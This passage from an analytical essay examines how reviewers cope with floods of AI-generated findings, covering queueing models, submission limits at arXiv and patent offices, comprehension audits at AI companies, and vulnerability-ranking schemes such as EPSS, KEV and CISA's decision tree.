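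Anthropic probably undercounts patches too. Some projects fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so the company has to scan for the fix with Claude. But to keep up with the reports, maintainers would have had to release more than six patches for every one that Anthropic found. The public list of individual findings is a poor guide to the rate of patching because Anthropic withholds the details of each finding until its disclosure window closes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the list still lagged far behind the dashboard in November, with only 217 findings marked as fixed.

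A more serious objection is that a report can leave the queue without a patch if the maintainer decides that it describes no vulnerability. The dashboard doesn't count these reports. By VulnCheck's tally, curl had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. It had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine, so it had accepted about a quarter of those it had decided. If every project accepted the same share, the 21 reports a day would still require about five patches a day, and maintainers were releasing three. The backlog would be growing by two a day instead of 18. The true figure is probably between the two, because curl is strict and outside firms had not reviewed the reports it was judging.

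### Two queues in a row

A finding usually passes through several queues in sequence. Suppose 20 true findings arrive each day, reviewers can check ten, and the people who fix them can handle three. After 100 days, 1,000 findings are waiting to be checked, 700 are waiting to be fixed, and 300 have been fixed.

The organisation now doubles its checking capacity to 20 a day. After the same 100 days, no findings are waiting to be checked, but 1,700 are waiting to be fixed, and the number fixed is still 300. The extra checking moved the backlog to the fixing stage without reducing it. Only more fixing capacity or fewer findings would have reduced it.

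Faster checking can still help here by showing which of the 1,700 are dangerous, so that the fixers can take those first, and by removing false findings before they reach anyone else. It would also raise output if the fixers were short of work, so the first step is to find out which stage is slowest.

In Anthropic's case, patching is the slowest stage for which there are figures. The number of reports that maintainers had received but not acknowledged rose from 145 in May to 1,452 by November, so reports were piling up before acknowledgement as well as before patching.

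Anthropic's shortage is at an earlier stage, in the human review of candidates. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) announced OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings straight to the projects that sign up. This removes Anthropic's review queue for those projects by moving the checking from outside firms to the maintainers. But the maintainers choose to take on this work, and they may prefer an unchecked report now to a checked one in six months.

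Deadlines do not add capacity either. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45, down from 90 days for both. Findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, are exempt. Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug, so maintainers can no longer count on months of secrecy. It may well be right, but a maintainer whose queue is already longer than 30 days will not clear it any faster because of the new date, and some users will then face a public flaw with no patch. Anthropic also includes patches with its reports when it can, which should help more because they reduce the service time.

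### When AI help lengthens the wait

So far, this section has treated the human work per finding as fixed. AI tools can reduce it, for instance by drafting a patch that a maintainer only has to check. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to work out when such help shortens the queue.

In their model, tasks arrive at random at a team that handles them either by hand or with AI. With AI, the first draft costs the team almost nothing. Somebody then reviews the draft, and if an error escapes, the team has to do rework. The human time for a task is the review time plus any rework, so on average

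hours with AI = review time + (chance that an error escapes × average rework).

In their main example, a review takes half an hour and each task has a 15% chance of an escaped error. A task takes 0.85 hours on average with AI, which implies about two hours and twenty minutes of rework per escaped error. Doing the task by hand takes one hour on average, so AI saves nine minutes a task, but the times vary much more. Most tasks take exactly half an hour and a few take several hours, so *v* is 1.25, compared with 0.10 for manual work.

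Suppose the team can supply one hour of attention per hour and half a task arrives each hour. By hand, utilisation is 0.5 and the formula gives

*W* = 1 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 hours.

With AI, utilisation falls to 0.425, and

*W* = 0.739 × 1.125 × 0.85 = 0.71 hours.

Each task takes less human time on average, and yet tasks wait longer before anybody starts on them. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. At higher loads the result reverses:

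| Tasks per hour | Mean wait by hand (hours) | Mean wait with AI (hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.76 | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 1.10 | grows without limit | 13.8 |
| 1.20 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

At 0.9 tasks an hour, a team working by hand is close to the point where waits explode. The time AI saves brings utilisation down from 0.9 to 0.765, which is worth far more than the extra unevenness costs. The general condition for AI to shorten the wait is

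(1 + *v* with AI) ÷ (1 + *v* by hand) < (*S* by hand ÷ *S* with AI)² × (1 − ρ with AI) ÷ (1 − ρ by hand).

The left side measures how much more uneven AI makes the work, and is 2.05 in the example. The right side measures how much unevenness the time savings can offset, and rises from 1.59 at 0.5 tasks an hour to 3.25 at 0.9.

The model also implies that mixing the two methods never gives the shortest wait, so if sending some tasks to AI helps, sending all of them helps more. This result assumes that every task is equally suitable for AI, which Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge is unrealistic.

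The variance wedge is real but small in this example. The waits in the table exclude the time spent working on the task itself. With that time included, the total is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with AI when tasks arrive at half a task an hour. AI adds at most about 75 seconds to this total at any load a manual team can handle. The wedge would matter much to people waiting only if rework were rarer and took much longer, or if AI saved less time on average.

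The result about overload matters more for swamped reviewers. A team that cannot keep up by hand can recover only if AI lowers the total human time per task, rework included, and if the team uses it on enough of the tasks. The minimum share, for a team with one hour of capacity per hour, is

(λ × *S* by hand − 1) ÷ [λ × (*S* by hand − *S* with AI)].

At 1.1 tasks an hour, this comes to 61%. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even full use of AI leaves utilisation at 1.02, so the backlog keeps growing.

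A tool that writes drafts in seconds can fail this test if its drafts take long to review. It can also appear to pass when it does not, if customers or another team have to deal with the errors that reviewers miss. The first team's records will then leave out the rework, and its queue will look healthier than the organisation's as a whole.

The 2026 flood differs from the model most in its arrival rate, which the model holds fixed. AI has helped maintainers somewhat with each report, but it has also sent them many more. In the example, AI cuts human time per task by 15%, and an 18% rise in arrivals cancels that saving. curl's reports rose four- to fivefold in two years. Naito describes the same limit, that volume times review time must not exceed capacity. If volume keeps compounding, it will overtake any one-off gain in speed.

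### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Reviewers can also keep the queue from growing by spending less time on each item. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a sensible response to congestion, even for a reviewer who is neither tired nor careless.

Suppose a quick look suggests that an AI draft has a chance *q* of containing an error. An error that escapes costs *K*. Review lowers the risk at a rate κ (kappa), which stands for the reviewer's skill, so that after *h* hours the chance of an error is *q*e^(−κ*h*). Each hour of review also has a cost θ (theta), because everything else in the queue waits while it goes on. The reviewer chooses *h* to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

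θ*h* + *Kq*e^(−κ*h*).

The first minutes of review lower the expected loss at a rate of κ*Kq* per hour, and they cost θ per hour. Later minutes achieve less, because the easiest errors have already gone. If the first minutes are not worth their cost, no review is. So the reviewer should check a draft only if

*q* > θ ÷ (κ*K*).

Above this threshold, the best review time is ln(κ*Kq* ÷ θ) ÷ κ hours.

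Bartolucci and Vivo use κ = 2 and *K* = 10 in one of their illustrations. With these values, when the queue is short and θ is 1, the reviewer checks every draft with more than a 5% chance of an error, and spends 54 minutes on one with a 30% chance. When the queue is long and θ is 4, the threshold rises to 20%, and the reviewer spends 12 minutes on the same draft.

A reviewer who follows the rule stops checking a draft once its remaining chance of an error falls to the threshold, which is 5% in the quiet period and 20% in the busy one. So within each period, every draft that gets a check leaves with the same chance of an error. In the busy period, a draft that starts with a 15% chance gets no check.

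The penalty θ comes from the queue. A few more minutes on every task raise utilisation, and the nearer the team is to capacity, the more those minutes add to everyone's wait. Longer reviews raise θ, but a higher θ favours shorter reviews, so the model's solution is the value of θ consistent with the review lengths it produces. In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate at 0.75 tasks an hour and make risky drafts more common. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets through riskier drafts.

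This is optimal only if the reviewer has correctly judged how much harm an escaped error would do. If *K* is high enough, as for a flaw that would let attackers take over servers, the threshold stays low even in a long queue, and the other tasks have to wait. The rule also needs a fair estimate of *q* from a quick look, which is hard to make when errors look plausible. An attacker who learned the threshold could aim just below it, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding some random checks where this is a risk. Other methods change which findings are reviewed first, or escalate fewer of them as the queue grows. It takes experiments to find out whether real reviewers cut back as the model predicts.

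### How far to trust the model

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to any real team, so the crossing point at 0.76 tasks an hour applies only to their example. The formula for overload is more reliable, because it only compares the hours of work arriving with the hours available.

The model also treats the team as a single pool of attention. In a project like curl, a newcomer can write a fix but cannot make Stenberg's judgement about whether a flaw matters. The team is limited by its scarcest skill, which may belong to a single person. That person's utilisation can be above 1 while the team as a whole has plenty of spare hours. AI could make this worse by taking over junior staff's work and adding to what senior staff have to review. Bartolucci and Vivo name a version with separate junior and senior stages as one of the most important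 extensions.

The model also simplifies rework. The formula counts it as part of the original job, as though the reviewer found and fixed the escaped error immediately after the review. In real projects, the error may surface months later and join the queue as a new job. The total hours are the same, so the overload condition still holds, but the predicted waits would change. The model also assumes that an error takes as long to fix after escaping a careful review as after escaping a hasty one. If careful review catches the worst errors first, long reworks will be rarer than the model implies.

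A team that wanted its own figures would have to record how long people spend on each item and link any later repair to the output that caused it. The team could estimate the average time per item fairly quickly. The variation would take much longer to measure, because it depends on a few errors that need very long repairs, and a team might go months without seeing one.

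## The case for limiting output to what people can review

When findings arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog stops growing only if reviewers gain capacity, spend less time on each finding, or receive fewer findings. People who favour limits expect an institution under pressure to cut the time per finding without admitting it. Naito describes how review then becomes nominal. Examiners decide some cases in batches, barely looking at them, and judge others by the applicant's reputation. They still approve and reject cases, and the office reports its usual output, so outsiders notice nothing.

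There is some evidence that this happens. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less valid.

On this view, pretending to review a finding is worse than openly refusing to review it, because other people rely on the approval. A doctor who follows a published trial assumes that the referees read it properly. An institution that accepts only the findings it can examine will keep some people waiting, but people can still rely on its approval.

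### Why extra reviewers only buy time

Suppose that the load on reviewers, which Naito measures as volume times review time, grows by a fraction *g* every year. Hiring and training add the same number of hours each year, a fraction *a* of the hours available at the start. If capacity begins at *s* times the load, the load catches up after *t* years, where

(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*).

The left side grows by multiplication and the right side by addition, so the two always meet if *g* is above zero.

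A team that is busy half the time (*s* = 2) and whose load grows by 30% a year reaches capacity in 2.6 years without new staff, or in 3.9 years if it adds a tenth of its original staff every year. With no other hiring, doubling the team at the outset delays that point by another 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Doubling it again costs twice as much and adds the same 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load, say from a much better filter, adds only 11.4 years.

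Slowing the growth of the load helps more. At 15% growth a year, the same team, starting at half capacity, could keep up for five years without new staff, and if the load stopped growing, the team would never reach capacity.

Growth has reached about 30% in some fields. Naito cites a count of mathematics papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Submissions in the first eight months of 2026 were 33.5% higher than in the same months of 2025. Growth like that can't continue forever, but four years of it would be enough to overwhelm the team in the example.

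### A limit that ignores content

An institution that limits submissions has to decide which ones to admit. If reviewers decide by reading them all, they use up the time that the limit is meant to save. If an AI system decides, somebody has to check it. Naito's design, Flow-by-Flow, therefore bases admission on things a clerk could count.

For a patent application, these might be the number of claims, pages and cited references. The office divides each count by the median for the field, taken from a fixed period, ideally before AI drafting became common. It treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together:

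score = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × max(1, *x*₃)^*w*₃.

Each *x* is a count divided by its median, and each *w* is a weight the office would estimate from its own records of review time. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the median on every count scores 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10. Without the floor at 1, it would score 0.4 and look trivial.

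Measuring several features of an application is better than measuring one, because applicants adapt. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth. When it introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but protected just as much. Applications have grown longer for two decades under fee schedules that make claims expensive and pages nearly free. Applicants find it harder to shrink every feature at once, though Naito expects language models to get better at it.

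The office also caps the total time its examiners spend on review, for instance at 100 hours a week. It uses its records to set the cap below the workload at which errors begin to rise, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. This protects the time examiners have for each case, but the backlog can still grow. Naito shows that if demand keeps compounding, the office can hold the backlog steady only by admitting an ever smaller share of new cases.

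People who exceed their allowance of submissions, or whose score is too high, need another way to submit. Naito sets four conditions for it. It must not require anyone to judge the content, and it must take none of the reviewers' time. Submitters must spend a verified person's time instead of money, because a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would shut out many others. They must spend that time separately on each submission, so that nobody can clear a thousand at once.

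Naito describes a waiting room to show that one scheme can meet all four conditions. The submitter shows identification, waits, shows it again and receives a code for a single submission. If the base wait is two hours, someone whose submission scores eight times the threshold waits sixteen hours. Naito does not recommend the waiting room, and it would hardly deter a valuable filing. If an application is worth 10,000 to its owner, waiting costs 30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the filing.

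Naito simulated how much time these measures would add, using 100,000 combinations of assumptions in which volume grew by 10 to 27% a year and the time per submission by 10 to 40%. In the median case, hiring alone failed in year five. A limit on submissions combined with the score lasted until year eight, and the median gain was three years.

The gain depends on how long the score keeps working. If applicants learn to beat it within about six years, the design outlasts hiring alone in fewer than half the runs. Naito thinks they might learn within one or two years. No institution has tried the score, so these figures reflect only the assumptions behind the runs.

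A plain limit on submissions per verified person is the simplest part of the design and has the strongest case. It needs no score or waiting room, and it never does worse than hiring alone if it takes no resources from hiring. When volume grows by 50 to 100% a year, it lasts longer in about 80% of simulation runs. If the time per submission stays constant, the limit is enough by itself for all 30 simulated years.

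### Limits already in use

arXiv has been adding restrictions for more than a year. Its moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper belongs on the site, which is a lighter task than peer review. In October 2025, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced, the computer science section stopped considering survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. 404 Media quoted arXiv's explanation that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write", and that hundreds of surveys were arriving. The rule saved moderators time by leaving the checking to journals and conferences.

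arXiv added two more rules in 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since January, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that do not exist, can be suspended for a year.

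Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that the effort of writing used to limit how many papers people submitted, and moderators restrained the few who submitted far more. AI tools have removed that limit. Monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, whereas the previous doubling took about eight years. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

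The rule has a large gap. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, rejected papers count towards the limit of two, but papers that a co-author submits do not. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the limit. That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average rise of almost 3% a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. But one month is weak evidence, and the total might have risen further without the limit.

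Such a limit may also fail to hold the total down for long. Naito's simulation assumes that total volume never exceeds twice its starting level. A limit of two papers a month per person doesn't guarantee this, because the total can still grow with the number of people who submit. Many of them may also be submitting well below the limit and could produce more with AI help. To guarantee a ceiling, arXiv would have to cap the total and choose among the submissions.

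The sender can also limit output, as Anthropic does by promising to agree on a reporting pace with maintainers. The publication deadline for each flaw runs from the date of the report, so slower reporting also spreads out the deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, which the company aims to publish within seven days.

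An agreed pace suits the problem better than a fixed number because the maintainers know how much they can handle. But the agreement binds only one sender. A project that agrees on ten reports a month with Anthropic may get fifty from other people with similar scanners. Curl, which had already closed its bug bounty, had to set its own limits on everyone. Findings can also pile up at the sender's end. In May, Anthropic's backlog included 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

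### Limiting work to what its authors can explain

A team can stay within any cap on output and still approve work that none of its members understands. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits for the leading AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they could not, the work would stop until they could.

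An audit covers a *contribution*, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or AI agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

Auditors follow the company's projects and choose what to examine within a fixed budget. They may pick a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because, judging by the records, nobody seems to have read it closely. They prepare without telling the team, then give its members too little notice to learn the material from scratch before the meeting.

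A fairly small number of random audits can detect a general loss of understanding. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so auditors looking for occasional lapses would have to rely more on warning signs.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose an answer. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so contributors have to say if they learned something afterwards. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect.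 The required depth varies:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; how the team worked and why it made its choices |
| Good familiarity | The main findings; the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models; the root causes of their behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, and the audit doesn't require knowledge that the field lacks.

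Bodkin and colleagues imagine a team that has built a program to run many training experiments and pass the best resulting model to other teams. The team lead describes the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, the lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead gives it the median score of the completed runs. An unfinished experiment could have won, and nobody in the room knows whether one did. The team fails the audit, even though somebody had reviewed every pull request.

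In their other example, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result and discards the first run without a good reason. The engineer can explain what happened and what the team did about it, so the team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. A pass therefore shows that people understand their work, but someone still has to check that the work is right.

After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including internal ones. The pause continues during an appeal and ends when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the gap. A gap in a less critical area leads to a conditional pass with a deadline. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

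The proposal lets a team produce as much as it likes if its members can explain whatever part an auditor picks. How tightly this limits output would depend on how often audits happen, and audits take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit. The auditors must also be experts, who are already scarce. Most contributions would never be audited, so much of the benefit would have to come from people reading their AI systems' work more carefully because it might be. No company has tried the proposal yet, and the pilot would not bind the company to stop anything.

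### Objections to limits

A limit that ignores content is as likely to delay a vital finding as a trivial one. Naito replies that overload delays findings too, and that a published rule at least lets people see who is waiting and complain about it. People can have a right to submit findings without a right to immediate attention, just as hospitals treat everyone but make some patients wait. A patent applicant would also keep the original filing date, so a rival could not use the wait to claim the invention first.

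The reply works reasonably well for patents and papers but is weaker for software, where an unfixed flaw can do harm while the report waits. The hospital comparison also counts against the design, because hospitals decide who waits by examining the patients. Naito would allow priority lanes for urgent types of case, but only if officials can recognise such cases by their form. Anthropic's exemption for flaws under attack depends on the content of the finding, and a sensible policy for software would probably need something similar.

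Comprehension audits could also hold back good work. If an AI system designs a faster training method that nobody can explain, the company may not use it, even if it works. Bodkin and colleagues accept this drawback until somebody can make a strong case that AI research is safe without human oversight.

Attackers do not follow any such limit, and Anthropic expects other models to find many of the same flaws, so a report it holds back to spare a maintainer may describe a flaw an attacker already knows. The best reply is that an unread report protects nobody either, but that is true only if the maintainer would not have read it. A sender can reduce the harm by reporting the worst flaws first, but Claude rates far more flaws as severe than maintainers do, so the sender will sometimes hold back the wrong ones. The exemption for flaws under attack helps only once somebody has noticed the attacks.

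Competition poses a similar problem for the audits, since a company that pauses may fall behind one that does not. Bodkin and colleagues want governments to require audits of all leading developers. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, though neither has agreed to let them test what its staff understand. Competition also weakens Naito's design, because applicants can take their business to an office without limits.

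Limits also tend to fall hardest on outsiders. A newcomer to arXiv needs an established author to vouch for them. If each person can post two papers a month, ten collaborators who take turns can post twenty, which puts someone who works alone at a disadvantage. The waiting room would be hardest on people who are disabled, live far away or live in poor countries, while a company could hire people to wait there.

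Naito answers that some rationing is unavoidable under overload, and that reviewers who fall back on reputation already disadvantage outsiders without leaving a record. An equal allowance for everyone, with waivers for hardship, is fairer than relying on reputation. This argument does not support arXiv's endorsement rule, which makes standing in the field a condition of entry. It also would not justify a cap in the courts, where people have a right to be heard.

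The most direct objection to the mathematics is that capacity might compound too. Naito agrees that if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as load, the load never catches up. Staff numbers are unlikely to grow by 30% a year for long, but AI tools could keep cutting the human time that each finding needs. Naito assumes that the gain from such tools is bounded, but they may well improve as fast as the tools that produce the findings. The defence of this assumption is that where a person is accountable for a decision, somebody must verify the AI tool's verdict, which takes human time.

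If findings grow by 30% a year and the staff stays the same size, the human time spent on each finding would have to fall by 23% a year to keep up. A check that takes an hour today would have to take 16 minutes after five years and about four minutes after ten. Four minutes might be enough for some findings if they come with a reproducer or a machine-checked proof. For a patent application or a long research paper, a reviewer with four minutes could do little more than read the AI tool's summary and trust it.

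## The case for ranking findings and reviewing only some

Ranking admits every finding, unlike a limit that ignores content, and reviewers start with those where delay or error would do the most harm. The rest wait, and when findings arrive faster than reviewers can check them, some are never reviewed. People who favour ranking accept this because most findings matter little. Microsoft published 975 security advisories in September 2026, and attackers used only three of those flaws, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026).

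### Which finding to take first

It can be better to start with a less serious finding that takes less time, because a long job delays everything behind it. The standard rule for this in queueing theory is the *cμ rule*, where *c* is the harm from leaving a finding open for a day and μ (mu) is the number of such findings a reviewer could finish in a day. The reviewer multiplies the two and starts with the finding that has the highest result.

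Suppose leaving finding A open causes 10 units of harm a day, and A takes two days to handle. Finding B causes 6 units a day and takes half a day. Dividing daily harm by handling time gives 5 for A and 12 for B, so B goes first even though A is more serious. B is then open for half a day and causes 3 units of harm, while A is open for two and a half days and causes 25, for a total of 28. If the reviewer starts with A, A causes 20 units and B causes 15, for a total of 35.

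The proof compares two neighbouring findings on the list, with daily costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and handling times *s*₁ and *s*₂. Handling the first before the second makes the second wait *s*₁ longer, which costs *c*₂*s*₁. The opposite order costs *c*₁*s*₂. So the first should stay ahead if *c*₁ ÷ *s*₁ is greater than *c*₂ ÷ *s*₂, which is the cμ rule. Swapping neighbours doesn't change how long any other finding waits, so a reviewer can keep swapping out-of-order neighbours until the whole list is in order, and each swap lowers the total cost.

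The rule assumes that every day of waiting does the same harm. But a secret flaw may do little harm until someone publishes it and a great deal afterwards, so a maintainer with a disclosure deadline also has to plan around that date. The harm from waiting is also an estimate, which for an unchecked report is roughly the chance that the report is true multiplied by the daily harm if it is.

### What priority does to everyone else's wait

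Take a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, with jobs that average two hours and vary moderately. In order of arrival, findings wait 18 hours on average. Now suppose the reviewer takes urgent findings first, without interrupting the job in hand. If urgent work alone makes up a utilisation of ρᵤ, the average waits are

urgent findings: ρ*R* ÷ (1 − ρᵤ)

other findings: ρ*R* ÷ [(1 − ρᵤ)(1 − ρ)],

where *R*, the average time left on the job in progress, is two hours. An urgent finding waits only for that job and for other urgent findings. The rest wait for everything ahead of them and also for urgent findings that arrive later.

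| Share marked urgent | Urgent findings wait (hours) | Other findings wait (hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2.0 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 32.7 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 94.7 |

The overall average wait is still 18 hours in every row, because urgent and other jobs take equally long here and reordering only shifts the waiting from some findings to others. With 10% marked urgent, this is a very good trade, since urgent findings wait 16 hours less and the rest wait less than two hours more.

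Prioritising helps even more when findings arrive faster than they can be reviewed. If utilisation rises to 1.1, a reviewer who works in order of arrival falls further behind on everything, while one who takes the urgent 10% first still gets to those in a little over two hours on average, and only the less urgent findings pile up.

Hospitals have tried ranking with software that looks for emergencies in medical scans and moves those scans up the radiologist's reading list. Arbabshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, tested it on 347 head scans that doctors had ordered as routine. The software moved 94 of them up the list, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19.

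Ranking mainly harms patients whose emergencies the software misses. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2021), Baltruschat and colleagues simulated a hospital's chest X-ray queue. With ranking, the average time to a report on a collapsed lung fell from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest rose from 890 minutes to 1,293 because some missed cases went to the back of the list. The software also doesn't always save time. Savage and colleagues (2024) studied a triage system for brain bleeds in actual use and found that radiologists did not report significantly faster. Moving a scan up the list can save little time when radiologists already clear the list quickly.

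### How security teams rank published flaws

Security teams long ranked flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. It describes how bad an attack could be but not how likely one is. EPSS, a newer score, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. CISA keeps a catalogue, called KEV, of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

These measures produce very different lists. Cisco Talos (2026), the network company's security research arm, counted about 3,700 CVEs with a CVSS score of 9 or more by mid-2026. EPSS gave 95% of them less than a 5% chance of attack. Only 32 had a chance of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already in CISA's catalogue, so defenders who followed the catalogue would have learned of just seven more from the score.

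Small chances add up, though. If the roughly 3,500 flaws below 5% had an average chance of only 1%, attackers would use about 35 of them within a month, which is more flaws than the top group contains. A team that patches only the top group can therefore use its time well and still leave most of the month's attacks unaddressed.

A decision tree combines several facts about a flaw without turning them into a single score. Since June, US civilian agencies have had to use one, under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). It asks four questions:

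- Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, and each agency answers the first for its own machines. This division makes sense because CISA can study a flaw once for everybody, but only the agency knows where it runs the software. AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals, reports in *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that agencies have three days to patch a flaw that meets three or more of the criteria. A flaw can therefore count as an emergency before anybody has used it in an attack.

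When CISA tried the decision tree at one large agency, only 1% of the cases needed a patch within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). In September, CISA announced the end of its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) links that decision to the same change of policy.

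The US National Vulnerability Database no longer tries to analyse every software flaw submitted to it. Its staff add severity scores and lists of affected products to the flaws' records, known as CVEs, so that other people can rank them. In 2025 they processed nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. Since 15 April, NIST, the federal standards institute that runs the database, has therefore routinely analysed only CVEs that meet set criteria (NIST, 2026). It labels the rest "lowest priority" and has moved nearly all of its old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone can request an analysis of a particular flaw by email.

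NIST admits that its criteria may miss some flaws with a serious impact. But users can at least see which entries nobody has analysed.

### How many new flaws need fast action

Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Attacks have grown much more slowly. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, Rosendahl (2026) compared figures up to the end of September with those from a year earlier. Published vulnerabilities (CVEs) had risen by 105% and known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV entries) by 37%, so the ratio of exploited flaws to published ones fell by about a third.

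Figures from security companies show the same pattern. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also found early exploitation "holding steady rather than accelerating" in the first half of the year.

Fewer than one in a hundred new flaws seems to need an emergency response, but that estimate depends on the definition. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) counts a flaw as "actionable" if it is in the KEV catalogue or has an EPSS score above 10%, which includes flaws that attackers have not yet used. Known attacks are also fewer than actual attacks. Attackers leave so many flaws alone partly because defenders patch them. If every organisation stopped patching the lowest-ranked flaws,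 attackers would have a good reason to start using them.

The ranking has to be quick. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rosendahl found that 29% of the 2026 flaws in CISA's catalogue entered it on the day they became public, but also that a third of the exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier, so a flaw that can wait this month may still need a patch next year.

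Patching everything at once is also risky. Hendrix and Faler cite November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which suggested that hasty patches were breaking systems.

This evidence is more encouraging for organisations that run software than for the people who write it. According to a forecast summarised in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), teams that patch live systems should expect a steady load, while teams that maintain code should expect roughly double. EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover published CVEs, so they don't help a maintainer who receives a private report. The maintainer has to judge the report from its contents, so ranking itself takes review time.

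### When to send AI output to a person

If nobody reads a bug report, the software stays as it was. Other AI output, such as a code change or a decision to remove a post, often takes effect even if nobody reviews it. In that case, the team needs a rule for which outputs a person should review.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive such a rule. Each output has a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and the team either accepts it or sends it to a queue of human reviewers. The best choice is to send it when

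expected loss if accepted ≥ cost of the review + cost of the delay it causes others.

The last term grows with the queue, so the threshold for review also rises, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold θ ÷ (κ*K*) does. Wang and Rachev add *drift*, a period in which the AI system makes more errors than its scores suggest, perhaps because it has started receiving unfamiliar kinds of work. Drift lowers the threshold if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion.

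Their simulation sets the expected loss from an output with score *s* at 50*s*² in normal times and 100*s*² during drift, and counts each review as a loss of 2. If one more review would delay nobody, the team should check outputs that score above 0.2, or above 0.14 during drift. If the review would cause delays that add a loss of 6, the thresholds rise to 0.4 and 0.28.

The reported savings look large:

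| Policy | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold depends on the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
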